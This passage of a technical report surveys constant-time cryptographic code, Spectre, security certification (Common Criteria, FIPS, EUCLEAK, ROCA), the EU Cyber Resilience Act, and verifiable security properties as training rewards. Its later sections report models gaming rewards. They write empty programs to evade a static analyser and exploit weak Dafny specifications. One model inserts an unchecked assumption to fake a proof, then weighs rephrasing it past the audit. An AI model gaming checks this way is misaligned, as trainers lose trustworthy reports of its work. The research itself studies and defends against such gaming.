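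The percentages reflect the mix of settings the researchers chose, not the software people typically run. Mainstream processors did better than the others, and not every leak is exploitable. But the search could also have missed leaks, because it used only eight traces per test and kept the messages and random numbers fixed. Bhargavan acknowledges the same limit for libcrux, whose developers code carefully to avoid such leaks but don't prove that the compiled program is free of them.

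In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced the branches to a few optimisations. To remove the branch from one function in the BearSSL library, they had to switch off three LLVM optimisations, because each could introduce a branch when the others did not. In their tests, using compiler options to disable the responsible optimisations removed every leak the compilers had added to constant-time programs. The average slowdown for any library was at most 3.3%. They don't claim to have found every such optimisation, and a new compiler version may add more.

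A more reliable solution is a compiler proven to preserve constant-time behaviour. Researchers have extended CompCert to do this, but Geimer and Maurice note that few projects use such compilers, which support fewer processors and produce slower code. Another solution is to let programmers tell an ordinary compiler which operations must stay free of branches. An earlier attempt to add this to LLVM was abandoned, but in October 2025 Julius Alexandre of Trail of Bits presented new work on it in *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM*.

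Until such support is common, developers need to check the compiled program, and tools for this continue to appear. *DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often each kind of instruction occurs in runs with different inputs. The tool correctly classified all the well-known examples it was tested on. However, counting instructions cannot reveal a table lookup at a secret position, because the lookup executes the same instructions for every secret and only the address differs.

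The pipeline in *FreeSBee* (2026) tracks where secrets go, compiles the program to avoid secret-dependent timing, and analyses the result using a model of how long instructions take. It also measures real runs and tests statistically whether their timing varies with the secret. The measurements can expose an error in the timing model, but the test can miss a difference if it uses too few runs or the wrong secrets.

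### Speculation and promises from the hardware

Even a perfect check of the compiled program can miss a leak like Spectre, which comes from instructions that the processor runs after a wrong prediction. Consider this code, where `table` has 64 entries and secret data comes after it in memory:

```
if i < 64:
    x = table[i]
    y = other[64 * x]
```

If an attacker supplies i = 70, the check fails and the program reads nothing. In the ordinary leakage model, the attacker observes only that the check failed, which is the same for every secret. But if the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it reads a secret byte and uses it to choose an address in `other`, which changes the state of the cache.

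A speculative leakage model treats the processor's predictions as extra inputs that the attacker controls, and it also records the branches and addresses on paths that the processor starts by mistake. A program is speculatively constant-time if two runs with different secrets produce the same recorded branches and addresses under every sequence of predictions. The code above fails because two values of the secret byte lead to different addresses in `other`.

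One repair is to keep a mask that becomes zero when the program is on a wrongly predicted path, and to apply it to `x` before using `x` in an address. Jasmin, a language for cryptographic code, has a type system that checks whether a program contains enough of these masks in the right places. Protecting a fast ML-KEM implementation against this variant of Spectre slows it by only about 1%. But the masks are ordinary code, so a compiler can undo them, just as it can undo a constant-time selection.

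All these models rely on promises about the hardware:

- **Instruction timing.** Every instruction outside the model's list of exceptions must take the same time for all values. Division is usually on the list, and Intel's manual confirms that its speed varies with the numbers. On some small processors, multiplication has to be on it as well.
- **Memory.** Caches and similar components may reveal which addresses a program uses, but not the values stored there.
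- **Prediction.** The processor must not guess in ways that the model leaves out. A model of mispredicted branches, for example, doesn't cover a processor that guesses the value of a load.
- **Clock speed.** The processor's speed must not depend on the data.

The last of these promises does not hold by default on many processors. They adjust their clock speed to the power they consume, which can depend on the data. As a result, a program can take longer for some secrets than for others, even if it executes the same instructions at the same addresses for every secret. Bernstein and colleagues cite attacks that exploit this.

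## What security certificates assert

A bank that orders a million payment cards can't measure the timing of every chip or check a proof about its code. It relies on a certificate, so what it knows about the cards depends on who examined them and what the examiners certified. None of the main schemes certifies that a product has no vulnerabilities. Common Criteria, the international standard behind most certificates for secure chips, comes closest. It certifies that evaluators looked for ways to break a stated list of requirements and found none that an attacker with stated capabilities could use.

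### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) and *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describe roughly these steps:

1. The vendor writes a security target. This document defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, what they must do, and how thoroughly the evaluators will check them. It also states what the vendor assumes about the product's users and surroundings. Vendors usually start from a protection profile, a template for one kind of product, such as smart cards.
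2. The vendor collects evidence that the product meets the target, such as design documents and test results.
3. A private, accredited laboratory compares the evidence with the target, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities.
4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate with a public report.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7 indicates how thorough the checking was. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether the finished product does what it should. At EAL4, they also study its design and a sample of its source code. The highest levels require a formally verified specification but not a formally verified implementation, as Janovsky and colleagues point out.

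The EAL doesn't indicate how demanding the requirements were. Suppose the echo server's vendor writes a target that requires every access to stay inside an array and assumes that all clients trust one another. The server with only its first patch could then earn a certificate, since leaking old data violates nothing in the target. A version of Windows was certified at EAL4 under a similar assumption. An analysis by Shapiro, which Janovsky and colleagues cite, showed that the evaluation had assumed a well-managed and non-hostile community of users, which few computers on the internet have.

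### Scoring an attack

The search for vulnerabilities has its own scale, called AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5. Evaluators look for possible weaknesses in the product and in published research, then try to exploit them. They give each attack points for five things and add them up. The standard's general table includes these values:

| What the attack needs | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
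| Time | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Skill | 0 (a layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (closely guarded secrets) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built tools) |

A product can pass at AVA_VAN 1 or 2 only if the evaluators find no attack that scores below 10. The minimum rises to 14 at level 3, 20 at level 4 and 25 at level 5. For example, suppose an expert (6 points) can break a product within a week (1) using public information (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The attack scores 12, so the product can pass at level 2 but not at level 3.

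A certified product can therefore have a flaw that its evaluators know about, as long as the attack scores enough points. The score can also fall later. An attack that takes an expert seven months to develop scores at least 25, with 19 points for the time and 6 for the skill. Once somebody publishes it, a competent engineer (3 points) with easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) may be able to repeat it in a day. The attack then scores 8, so the unchanged product would fail at every level. AI models can lower a score in the same way if they let people with little training do an expert's work.

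Smart-card evaluators use a different table, which gives separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. This makes sense because a criminal who buys a finished tool doesn't have to redo the research.

A Common Criteria certificate means that when evaluators examined one version of a product in one configuration, they judged that it could resist attackers of a certain strength.

### EUCC and FIPS 140-3

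In January 2024 the EU adopted EUCC, a common scheme based on Common Criteria, to replace its members' separate schemes. It has applied since February 2025. Its two levels are "substantial", which requires AVA_VAN 1 or 2, and "high", which requires 3, 4 or 5. Certificates normally last at most five years, during which their holders must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse how these affect the product.

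A certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US standard that Canada also uses, provides less assurance about attacks. The standard applies to cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt, sign and store keys. An accredited laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms and computes them correctly on test inputs. The module must also meet requirements in areas such as self-tests, key handling and physical protection, which get stricter over four levels. US and Canadian agencies then certify a particular version on particular platforms, normally for five years. The standard has no equivalent of AVA_VAN's open-ended search, so a module can be certified even if nobody has looked for a new kind of attack on it.

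A product can be certified even when its public documents reveal a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues cite researchers who found critically flawed random-number generators by reading the public documents of products certified under FIPS 140.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Two flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon show how long a vulnerability can survive these evaluations.

The first, ROCA, affected RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who works out the primes can compute the private key. Infineon's library chose primes with a special structure instead of drawing from all primes of the right size. An attacker could use that structure to compute a private key from the public key alone. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) calls the attack feasible for commonly used key lengths, including 1,024 and 2,048 bits. The keys encrypted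 and signed correctly, so ordinary functional tests would not have revealed the flaw.

The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, a page by the researchers who discovered it. Some of the devices had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, and some under Common Criteria at EAL5+ (EAL5 with some stricter requirements added). Infineon learned of the flaw in the first week of February 2017 (Entrust, *Impact of ROCA on SSL*, 2017), so it had gone unnoticed for about five years.

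Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had helped to discover ROCA, found 16 affected smart-card certificates with an automated search. They also describe how slowly the news reached Estonia, whose identity cards contained a vulnerable chip. In June 2017 a memo to EU members named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government did not understand that its cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote. Anyone who followed the references between certificates from the two products would have found two Infineon chips and over a hundred other certificates, but not Estonia's, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same library.

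The second flaw lasted longer. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes an attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. It signs messages with a method called ECDSA, which uses a new secret number k for each signature. If d is the private key, h a number computed from the message, and r and s the two parts of the signature, then

s = (h + r·d) / k, and therefore d = (s·k − h) / r,

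where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate d and make a copy of the device.

Infineon's library divided by k using Euclid's algorithm, whose steps took more or less time depending on the numbers involved. The library first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too short to protect it. With a probe near the chip, an attacker could record the electromagnetic signal for a few minutes and recover the key later. The recovery took Roche about 24 hours, and a more polished version would take less than an hour. The attacker also needs physical access to open the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche therefore advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect against fake login pages, a much more common danger.

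Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations. The chip families listed in the paper account for 77 certifications and 27 smaller updates. The chips that protect keys in computers were evaluated at AVA_VAN 4, and the others at AVA_VAN 5, the highest level.

Clean results from 77 independent evaluations would be strong evidence. Even if each had only a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 77 missed it would be 0.95^77, or about 2%. The actual evaluations probably missed it for shared reasons. Evaluators could build on earlier evaluations of similar chips, and a 2020 paper had called this version of Euclid's algorithm safe because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it. Roche believes EUCLEAK is the first such attack.

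### What studies of certified products found

Janovsky and colleagues automatically matched Common Criteria certificates with entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 of 1,631 active certificates and 274 of 3,725 archived ones, or about 7% overall. When they checked a sample of the matches, 89% were correct.

The 7% figure almost certainly underestimates how many certified products have had known flaws. The tool could link only 684 certificates to a product listed in the database, and 362 of those, just over half, had a vulnerability. But half is probably too high, because products often enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in them. Across all the smart cards, the tool found only two different vulnerabilities, ROCA and one other, apparently because the industry seldom reports flaws through public databases.

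About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public on the day of certification, though some of these may be matching errors or flaws in functions outside the security target. Buffer overflows were the most common type, and the overall mix of types resembled that of open-source software.

Products with higher assurance levels did not have noticeably fewer known vulnerabilities. The correlation between a product's EAL and its number of known vulnerabilities was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between EAL and average severity was −0.28, so flaws in products with higher levels tended to be less serious. For AVA_VAN, the correlations were −0.08 with number and −0.34 with severity. These results suggest that thorough evaluation prevents some of the worst flaws, but they don't prove it, because products with high levels also tend to be simpler and to face less public scrutiny.

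### Fixes that nobody has evaluated

A certificate covers one version of a product, so evaluators have not examined a version that is fixed later. Users may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate. When Roche published EUCLEAK, Infineon had a working fix, but as far as Roche knew, it had not yet passed an evaluation. Infineon offered Roche a fixed chip to test. Roche declined because the fix would have been hard to check without the source code, and left the testing to the evaluation laboratories, which do see the code.

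Most devices with these chips cannot receive a new version of the library. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's library with its own in May 2024, but only in newly made keys.

Common Criteria lets vendors make small changes to a certified product without a new evaluation. The vendor describes the change in an impact analysis, and the certification body issues a maintenance update. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products in which a vulnerability had appeared since certification. One left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual to ensure it stayed switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Several described the flaw as outside the scope of the security target, but the reasons appeared only in the confidential impact analysis.

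Vendors don't seem to withdraw certificates because of published flaws either. Of 43 certificates that ended within a year, only two belonged to products with a recorded vulnerability.

EUCC partly remedies this by letting a vendor have its process for making and delivering patches evaluated along with the product, then use that process after certification. This gives users some reason to trust the next patch, but the evidence is about the vendor's process, and a careful process can still produce a faulty patch.

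### The case for certification and against it

Despite these failures, certification makes a vendor write down its requirements and assumptions, which few vendors do otherwise. It also gives outside specialists access to source code that the public never sees, and it records who made the claim. The public documents can be useful even when the evaluation has missed something. Roche used them to identify which Infineon chip families contained the vulnerable library. EUCLEAK took a specialist two years of intermittent work, so the certified chips were at least hard to break.

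Critics have complained since the early 2000s that certification costs too much for the assurance it gives. According to Janovsky and colleagues, it can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which favours large vendors. Much of the effort goes into checking documents about the vendor's development process, on the assumption that a good process usually leads to a secure product. The vendor also writes the security target, chooses the laboratory and pays it. A laboratory that fails too many products risks losing customers to a more lenient one. Only accreditation and the certification body's review discourage such leniency.

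In light of EUCLEAK, the strongest criticism of certificates is that they are least informative about new kinds of attack. Evaluators are good at checking whether a chip resists attacks they know, which are also the ones most criminals use. But the 77th clean evaluation adds little evidence to the first few unless the evaluators tried something new.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

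The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers nearly all hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. One of its requirements is that products "be made available on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions", but it doesn't define "known".

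The word "known" often makes it possible to check a claim that nobody could otherwise check. A manufacturer lists a product's components, looks each one up in the vulnerability databases and checks whether any recorded flaw is exploitable in the product. An inspector can later repeat the search with the records that existed on the release date. If they included an exploitable flaw, the product broke the rule. Selling the echo server doesn't break this rule if its manufacturer has never heard of its leak, but shipping it unchanged after a researcher has reported the leak does.

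Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a commercial guide, reports that the European Commission's explanatory documents treat a flaw as known if it is in a public database or if the manufacturer knows of it from non-public information. An inspector would need the manufacturer's internal records to prove the second kind of knowledge. The guide adds that other protections in the product can make a flaw unexploitable, and that the rule applies when the product goes on the market. These readings don't have the force of law, and the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*, which the guide relies on, do not represent the Commission's official position.

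A rule that depends on what manufacturers know can also give them a reason not to look for flaws. The Act counters this by requiring "effective and regular tests and reviews" and a machine-readable list of components. But manufacturers only have to list the components a product uses directly, so a flaw in a component of one of those components can go unnoticed. It is also unclear how much testing counts as effective. If a widely available AI model could have found a flaw cheaply, a manufacturer that never ran one may struggle to defend its tests.

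After launching a product, manufacturers must fix its vulnerabilities "without delay", taking the risks into account, for as long as they support it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidance lets manufacturers weigh the danger of a flaw against good reasons for a short wait, such as fixing several flaws in one release.

For most products, the manufacturer itself checks and declares compliance. Stricter procedures apply to "important" products, such as browsers and password managers, and to "critical" ones, such as smart cards. These procedures can involve an outside assessor, called a notified body, which generally needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report. Breaking the main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

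The rule about known exploitable vulnerabilities, like most of the Act, does not apply until 11 December 2027. In February 2026 the industry group DIGITALEUROPE asked, in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), for the dates to depend on when the technical standards are ready. The Commission has since proposed giving the standards bodies two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). But in July 2026 it confirmed the 2027 date for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

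The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. "Actively exploited" means there is reliable evidence of an attack, so this duty also depends on what someone has observed. The duty covers products already on the market, but the rest of the Act will apply to products launched before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date.

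## Checkable security properties as training rewards

The EU's rule about known exploitable vulnerabilities is workable because an inspector can check it. Training an AI model to write secure code also requires a rule that can be checked, in this case by a machine, and that rule has to be harder to get around. A manufacturer may look for a loophole once, but a training run makes many thousands of attempts and reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the trainer intended it.

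No automatic check can score "this code is secure" as a whole, but several narrower properties can each supply a verifiable reward:

| Property | Checker | What a pass means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles in a memory-safe language with unsafe code banned | Compiler | The program's own code follows the language's memory rules on every input | Unsafe code in libraries, compiler bugs, crashes, leaks like flaw 2 |
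| No sanitizer report during tests | Sanitizer and test inputs | None of these runs made an error that the sanitizer recognises | All other inputs, and errors the sanitizer misses |
| No alarms from a sound analysis | Static analyser | No input causes an error of the class it covers | Every other class of error |
| Proof of memory safety | Proof checker | Every memory access is valid, for every input the theorem covers | Whether the program does its job or sends the right bytes |
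| Proof of function | Proof checker and a written specification | The program does what the specification requires | Whatever the specification omits or gets wrong |
| Two-run secrecy check | Fuzzer or proof tool, applied to two copies | Changing the secret changes nothing an outsider sees, in the pairs tried (fuzzer) or in all pairs (proof) | Channels outside the model, often including timing, and secrets wrongly marked public |
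| No authorisation or design flaws | None until somebody writes a policy, then tests or a proof | The program enforces that policy, in the cases tested or in all cases | Whether the policy is right |

Compilers, sanitizers, analysers and memory-safety proofs can check code against the rules of the language and the sizes of the arrays. Other checks require somebody to write down what the program should do, which data is secret or who may read it. For example, once somebody specifies that customers may read only messages they sent or received, a test can log in as one customer, request a message that customer neither sent nor received, and score the program on whether it refuses.

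### Building a reward for the echo server

Suppose a trainer asks a model to write the echo server, and gives a reward of 1 if a proof checker accepts a proof that the server never leaves its arrays. This program earns the full reward:

```
repeat forever:
    receive a packet into in[0..255]
```

A program that never replies makes no copy that could go wrong, so the proof is trivial. If a model found this program early in training, the reward would not teach it anything else.

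The trainer can rule out the silent server by also requiring the server to echo every well-formed packet. A packet is well formed if it passes both length checks, n ≤ 64 and n + 1 ≤ r, and the reply must then be `in[1]` to `in[n]`. But the server with only its first patch also meets this requirement, because it echoes all well-formed packets correctly. The one-byte packet that triggers flaw 2 is not well formed, so the requirement doesn't apply to it.

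A rule about malformed packets would close this gap, but the trainer would have to realise that malformed packets are the danger. Noninterference rules out the leak without the trainer knowing this, because it requires that one client's packets never affect another client's reply. Noninterference alone would not have been enough either, since a server that never replies would also satisfy it.

| Server | Stays in its arrays | Echoes well-formed packets | Keeps clients' data apart |
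|---|---|---|---|
| Never replies | yes | no | yes |
| First patch only | yes | yes | no |
| Both length checks | yes | yes | yes |

How the trainer combines the checks also matters. If each check is worth one point, a server that never responds earns two points, the same as a working server that leaks. If the trainer gives a reward only for passing all three, both servers earn nothing, but a model that never passes all three gets no information about which of its attempts came closest.

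The score also depends on how strong each checker is. With the faulty C check, n ≤ r − 1, the server leaks only when it receives an empty packet. An attempt to prove secrecy would fail, but the code would still get a full score from a fuzzer that never sends an empty packet.

### Tests and static analysis as rewards

Rewards for coding usually come from tests, and tests often accept wrong answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a search for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the reference solution. In one round of attacks, the search found such patches for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. A more persistent attacker, such as a model in training, might find more.

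Static analysis seems a natural addition, since it can detect insecure code that no test exercises. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for this purpose that tracks unchecked user input, as analysers for SQL injection do. When they rewarded a model only for code in which the detector found no vulnerabilities, the model learned to write empty programs and comments, a real example of the silent server problem.

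They then averaged two scores:

reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

Quality is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise, function is the share of unit tests the program passes, and α sets their relative weight. A program that won't run gets −1. On a set of database tasks prone to SQL injection, training with this reward beat the other training methods at all three model sizes tested. However, the same detector was used in both training and evaluation, so part of the improvement could come from code whose flaws it missed.

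A small pilot in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) shows why the two scores belong together, because code that doesn't work can easily avoid security flaws. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, found no security flaws in any of the trained model's programs. But only 60% of the programs had valid syntax, and the model passed at least one test on only 5% of the problems.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that static analysers are poorly suited to this kind of training because each covers a fixed set of weaknesses, many need a complete program that compiles, and they are too slow to score thousands of attempts at every step. They instead use an eight-billion-parameter language model to judge whether code contains a given kind of weakness. The reward gives 2 points for code the judge considers secure.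 To discourage empty programs, it subtracts 2 points if the answer is less than half as long as the one the code-writing model gave before training.

This raised a combined measure of safety and function by about 10%. But the reward is no longer verifiable, because a model's judgement sets the score. Averaged over four benchmarks, the judge missed 19% of the vulnerable samples, and about 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A model in training could learn to write the kinds of flaw its judge misses.

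### Training against a program verifier

A verifier such as Dafny proves properties of code, including for inputs that no test covers. The weak point is then the specification, as Tan (2026) found midway through a set of experiments in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*.

Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 618 programming problems. Each had an English description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but Dafny could not prove it correct, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it altered the specification or told Dafny to assume a false statement. On 265 problems kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

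Then Tan read some of the answers. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, so the model's program returned 0. In another, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. Tan calls this specification hacking. Dafny's verification was correct, and the checks against cheating found nothing because the model had not changed the specifications.

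To get cleaner problems, Tan had a Claude model rate 2,334 of them on difficulty, how faithfully the specification captured the task, and how much of the answer the specification gave away. On the 1,149 that passed, the average reward from the same kind of training peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%.

In a further experiment, a model could read Dafny's error messages and try each problem up to four times. It solved 31.1% of the problems. This does not show that the error messages helped, because the new model was also four times larger and the reward had changed. In the logged attempts on held-out problems, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try. After a failed proof, the model often submitted almost nothing instead of repairing its work.

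Some of the difficulty comes from how this kind of training learns. The model makes K attempts at a problem, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all K get the same score, there is nothing to reinforce. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

If each of eight attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.7%, so the model learns nothing from more than nine groups in ten. Tan made the reward more accurate and much rarer by removing the easy but meaningless problems.

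### When the model writes the specification

Writing specifications by hand is slow, so researchers have trained models to write them too. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. From a set of 20,000 programs, it used 3,000 as examples for the models to imitate and another 4,500 for reinforcement learning.

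At first, a specification earned a reward if it had valid syntax and Dafny could prove that the program met it. The share of specifications that verified rose, but the specifications got worse because the models left out any clause that was hard to prove and kept trivial ones. The reward didn't discourage this, because every program satisfies an empty specification.

The remedy was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If Pre and Post are the reference's conditions, and Pre′ and Post′ are the model's, Dafny has to prove two things:

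- Pre ⇒ Pre′, so the new specification covers every input the reference covers.
- Pre ⇒ (Post′ ⇒ Post), so on those inputs it promises at least as much.

An empty specification fails the second test unless the reference is empty too. With this reward, the quality of the specifications stopped falling, though a slightly smaller share of them verified. On 300 harder programs, each combining several functions, the largest model produced a verified specification 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% after imitation alone.

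This method is also limited for security because its references came from a Claude model that described what each program does rather than what its users need. An accurate description of the leaking echo server would include the leak, and a model could still earn full marks for that description.

### Freezing the specification

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a specification that it may not change. The model writes the program and the proof, and has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors and resubmit. An audit of each submission also extracts the specification from the program and compares it with the original, clause by clause. The audit then searches for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as assumptions, axioms and unfinished lemmas.

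The score starts from Ω, the weighted share of the required proof obligations that the verifier could confirm. Suppose a task has two postconditions and one requirement that the program finish, and an attempt proves everything except one postcondition. Postconditions have weight 1 and termination has weight 0.25, so

Ω = (1 × 1/2 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.6.

The environment counts the obligations before the model starts. A model therefore can't raise its score by adding easy claims of its own, such as a loop invariant that merely states `true`. Bonuses and penalties then put the possible outcomes in this order:

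| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof that works only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

The partial credit made a large difference. With it, a model with 35 billion parameters went from solving 66.1% of 124 held-out tasks to solving 93.5%. The tasks came from DafnyBench, a collection of small Dafny programs. An otherwise identical run that gave a reward of 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else reached 71.0%. Both final scores are for the best version of the model, chosen on the same 124 tasks, so both are probably a little too high. But the gap between them is 28 tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck.

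Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, the figure fell to nearly zero. In one episode, the task's specification was impossible to satisfy. The model identified this and inserted an unchecked assumption, which led the verifier to report that everything was proved. After the audit rejected the submission, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently phrased assumption would pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this half of the audit is a list of forbidden constructs, so it can miss any that aren't listed.

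They also trained the model on SWE-Proof, which comes from real bug reports in Python projects. For each bug, the model writes and proves a small formal program with the behaviour a fix should have. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 56.3% to 100%. Ma and colleagues then asked for the fix as well, and graded it with the project's own tests, which the model could not see. By the end of that experiment, the model had a complete proof for 95 of the 109 held-out bugs but had fixed only 79. In at least 16 cases, the proof was valid but the bug remained, because the proof covered only the small formal program and only the hidden tests checked the project's code.

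### What "verified" meant in two pipelines

A trainer who uses a verifier's verdict as a reward should know what the verdict covers. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions about a program that comes with a proof:

- Did the verifier accept it?
- Does the proof refer to the separate specification?
- Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

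Vempaty and colleagues investigated the second question by rebuilding a pipeline that Li and colleagues designed in 2025, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates the verified program into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and ran the pipeline ten times on each of 164 simple problems from the benchmark HumanEval. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that named a function or predicate from the separate specification file. On two harder benchmarks, the figures were 2.7% and 2.3%.

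Most of the gap arises because 94.7% of the accepted programs on HumanEval had no postcondition. Li and colleagues' pipeline shows the model an example that also lacks one. The example instead has a main program with `expect` statements, which compare results with expected values. Dafny assumes these statements hold during verification and tests them only when the program runs.

Vempaty and colleagues avoid calling the other 98% meaningless. Dafny still had to prove everything else it normally requires, including that array accesses stay in bounds and that loops end. A useful postcondition can also fail their check. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` fully specifies a method that doubles a number, but it fails because it doesn't refer to anything in the specification file. Conversely, a postcondition passes if it mentions a predicate from that file, even one that is true of everything. The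 check measures whether a pipeline organises its files in a certain way, not how good its specifications are.

Of the 1,640 programs, 1,519 passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, but only 1,270 passed an extended set. Dafny had therefore accepted at least 355 programs that gave a wrong answer or failed to run properly, and a reward based on acceptance alone would have gone to every one of them.

The other pipeline, their own, produces Rust and rejects any component whose proof doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs on one benchmark (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 on another (14.8%) failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would pass verification. But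 a failure could also come from the translation into Rust, the code around the verified components, a time limit or a mistake in the tests, and the totals don't separate these causes.

### Testing the specification

Freezing the specification and banning assumptions would not have stopped the Cowbell answer, which left the specification unchanged and made no assumptions. It would have earned the top score under Ma and colleagues' rules. The defence against a weak specification is to test it with wrong answers that it should reject.

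*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this idea. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification that at least two people reviewed. The median task has 5 correct examples and 12 incorrect ones. In one task, the program has to remove the third number from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The specification must accept 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject 1, 2, 4, which is also missing the 5.

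When a model writes its own specification for a task, it can err in two directions. With Post for the reviewed postcondition and Post′ for the model's, the benchmark checks both on all valid inputs:

- Post′ ⇒ Post. If this fails, the model's specification allows wrong answers.
- Post ⇒ Post′. If this fails, it forbids some right ones.

The evaluator first looks for a proof of each implication and, if it finds none, tests the implication on the examples. When a task requires the model to write code, a specification and a proof, the proof must show that the code meets the reviewed specification, not the model's own. Otherwise the model could restate its code as a specification and prove that the two agree.

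In 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best general-purpose model that Ye and colleagues tried, but it found a proof on the first attempt for only 4.9% of the tasks. Proofs have since become much easier to obtain, even without further training. Tan built a system that splits a Lean task into smaller goals, returns error messages to an unchanged model, and further splits any goal the model fails to prove. The system solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved VERINA tasks, and it raised the success rate on a pilot set from another benchmark from 46.2% to 69.2%.

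Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. Vempaty and colleagues applied it and three other checks to 1,316 of their Rust programs that had already passed verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 passed all four checks. The other 781 appeared to work, so the problem was probably in their specifications. A reward based on proof alone would not distinguish these specifications from complete ones.

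For the echo server, one wrong answer to include in the test would be a reply of 64 As to a one-byte packet, after another client has sent those As. A specification that covers only well-formed packets accepts this reply, which exposes the gap. But whoever writes the test must already have thought of the leak. Putting an old bug back to see whether the proof fails has the same drawback. Noninterference is more useful here because it is a general rule that people can state before they know how a program might leak. But none of these training experiments rewarded a proof of secrecy. They rewarded functional correctness or the absence of specific listed weaknesses.

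### A chain of checks on a Linux video parser

*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification applied several of these checks to part of the Linux kernel, without training a model. A USB camera sends the computer a description of its video formats, and this code reads it. The code had a buffer overflow in 2008 and, in 2024, an out-of-bounds write that attackers used to unlock phones. The code counts the entries in the description to decide how much memory it needs, then goes through them again to store them. The 2024 flaw arose because the second pass could store more entries than the first had counted, and so write past the end of that memory.

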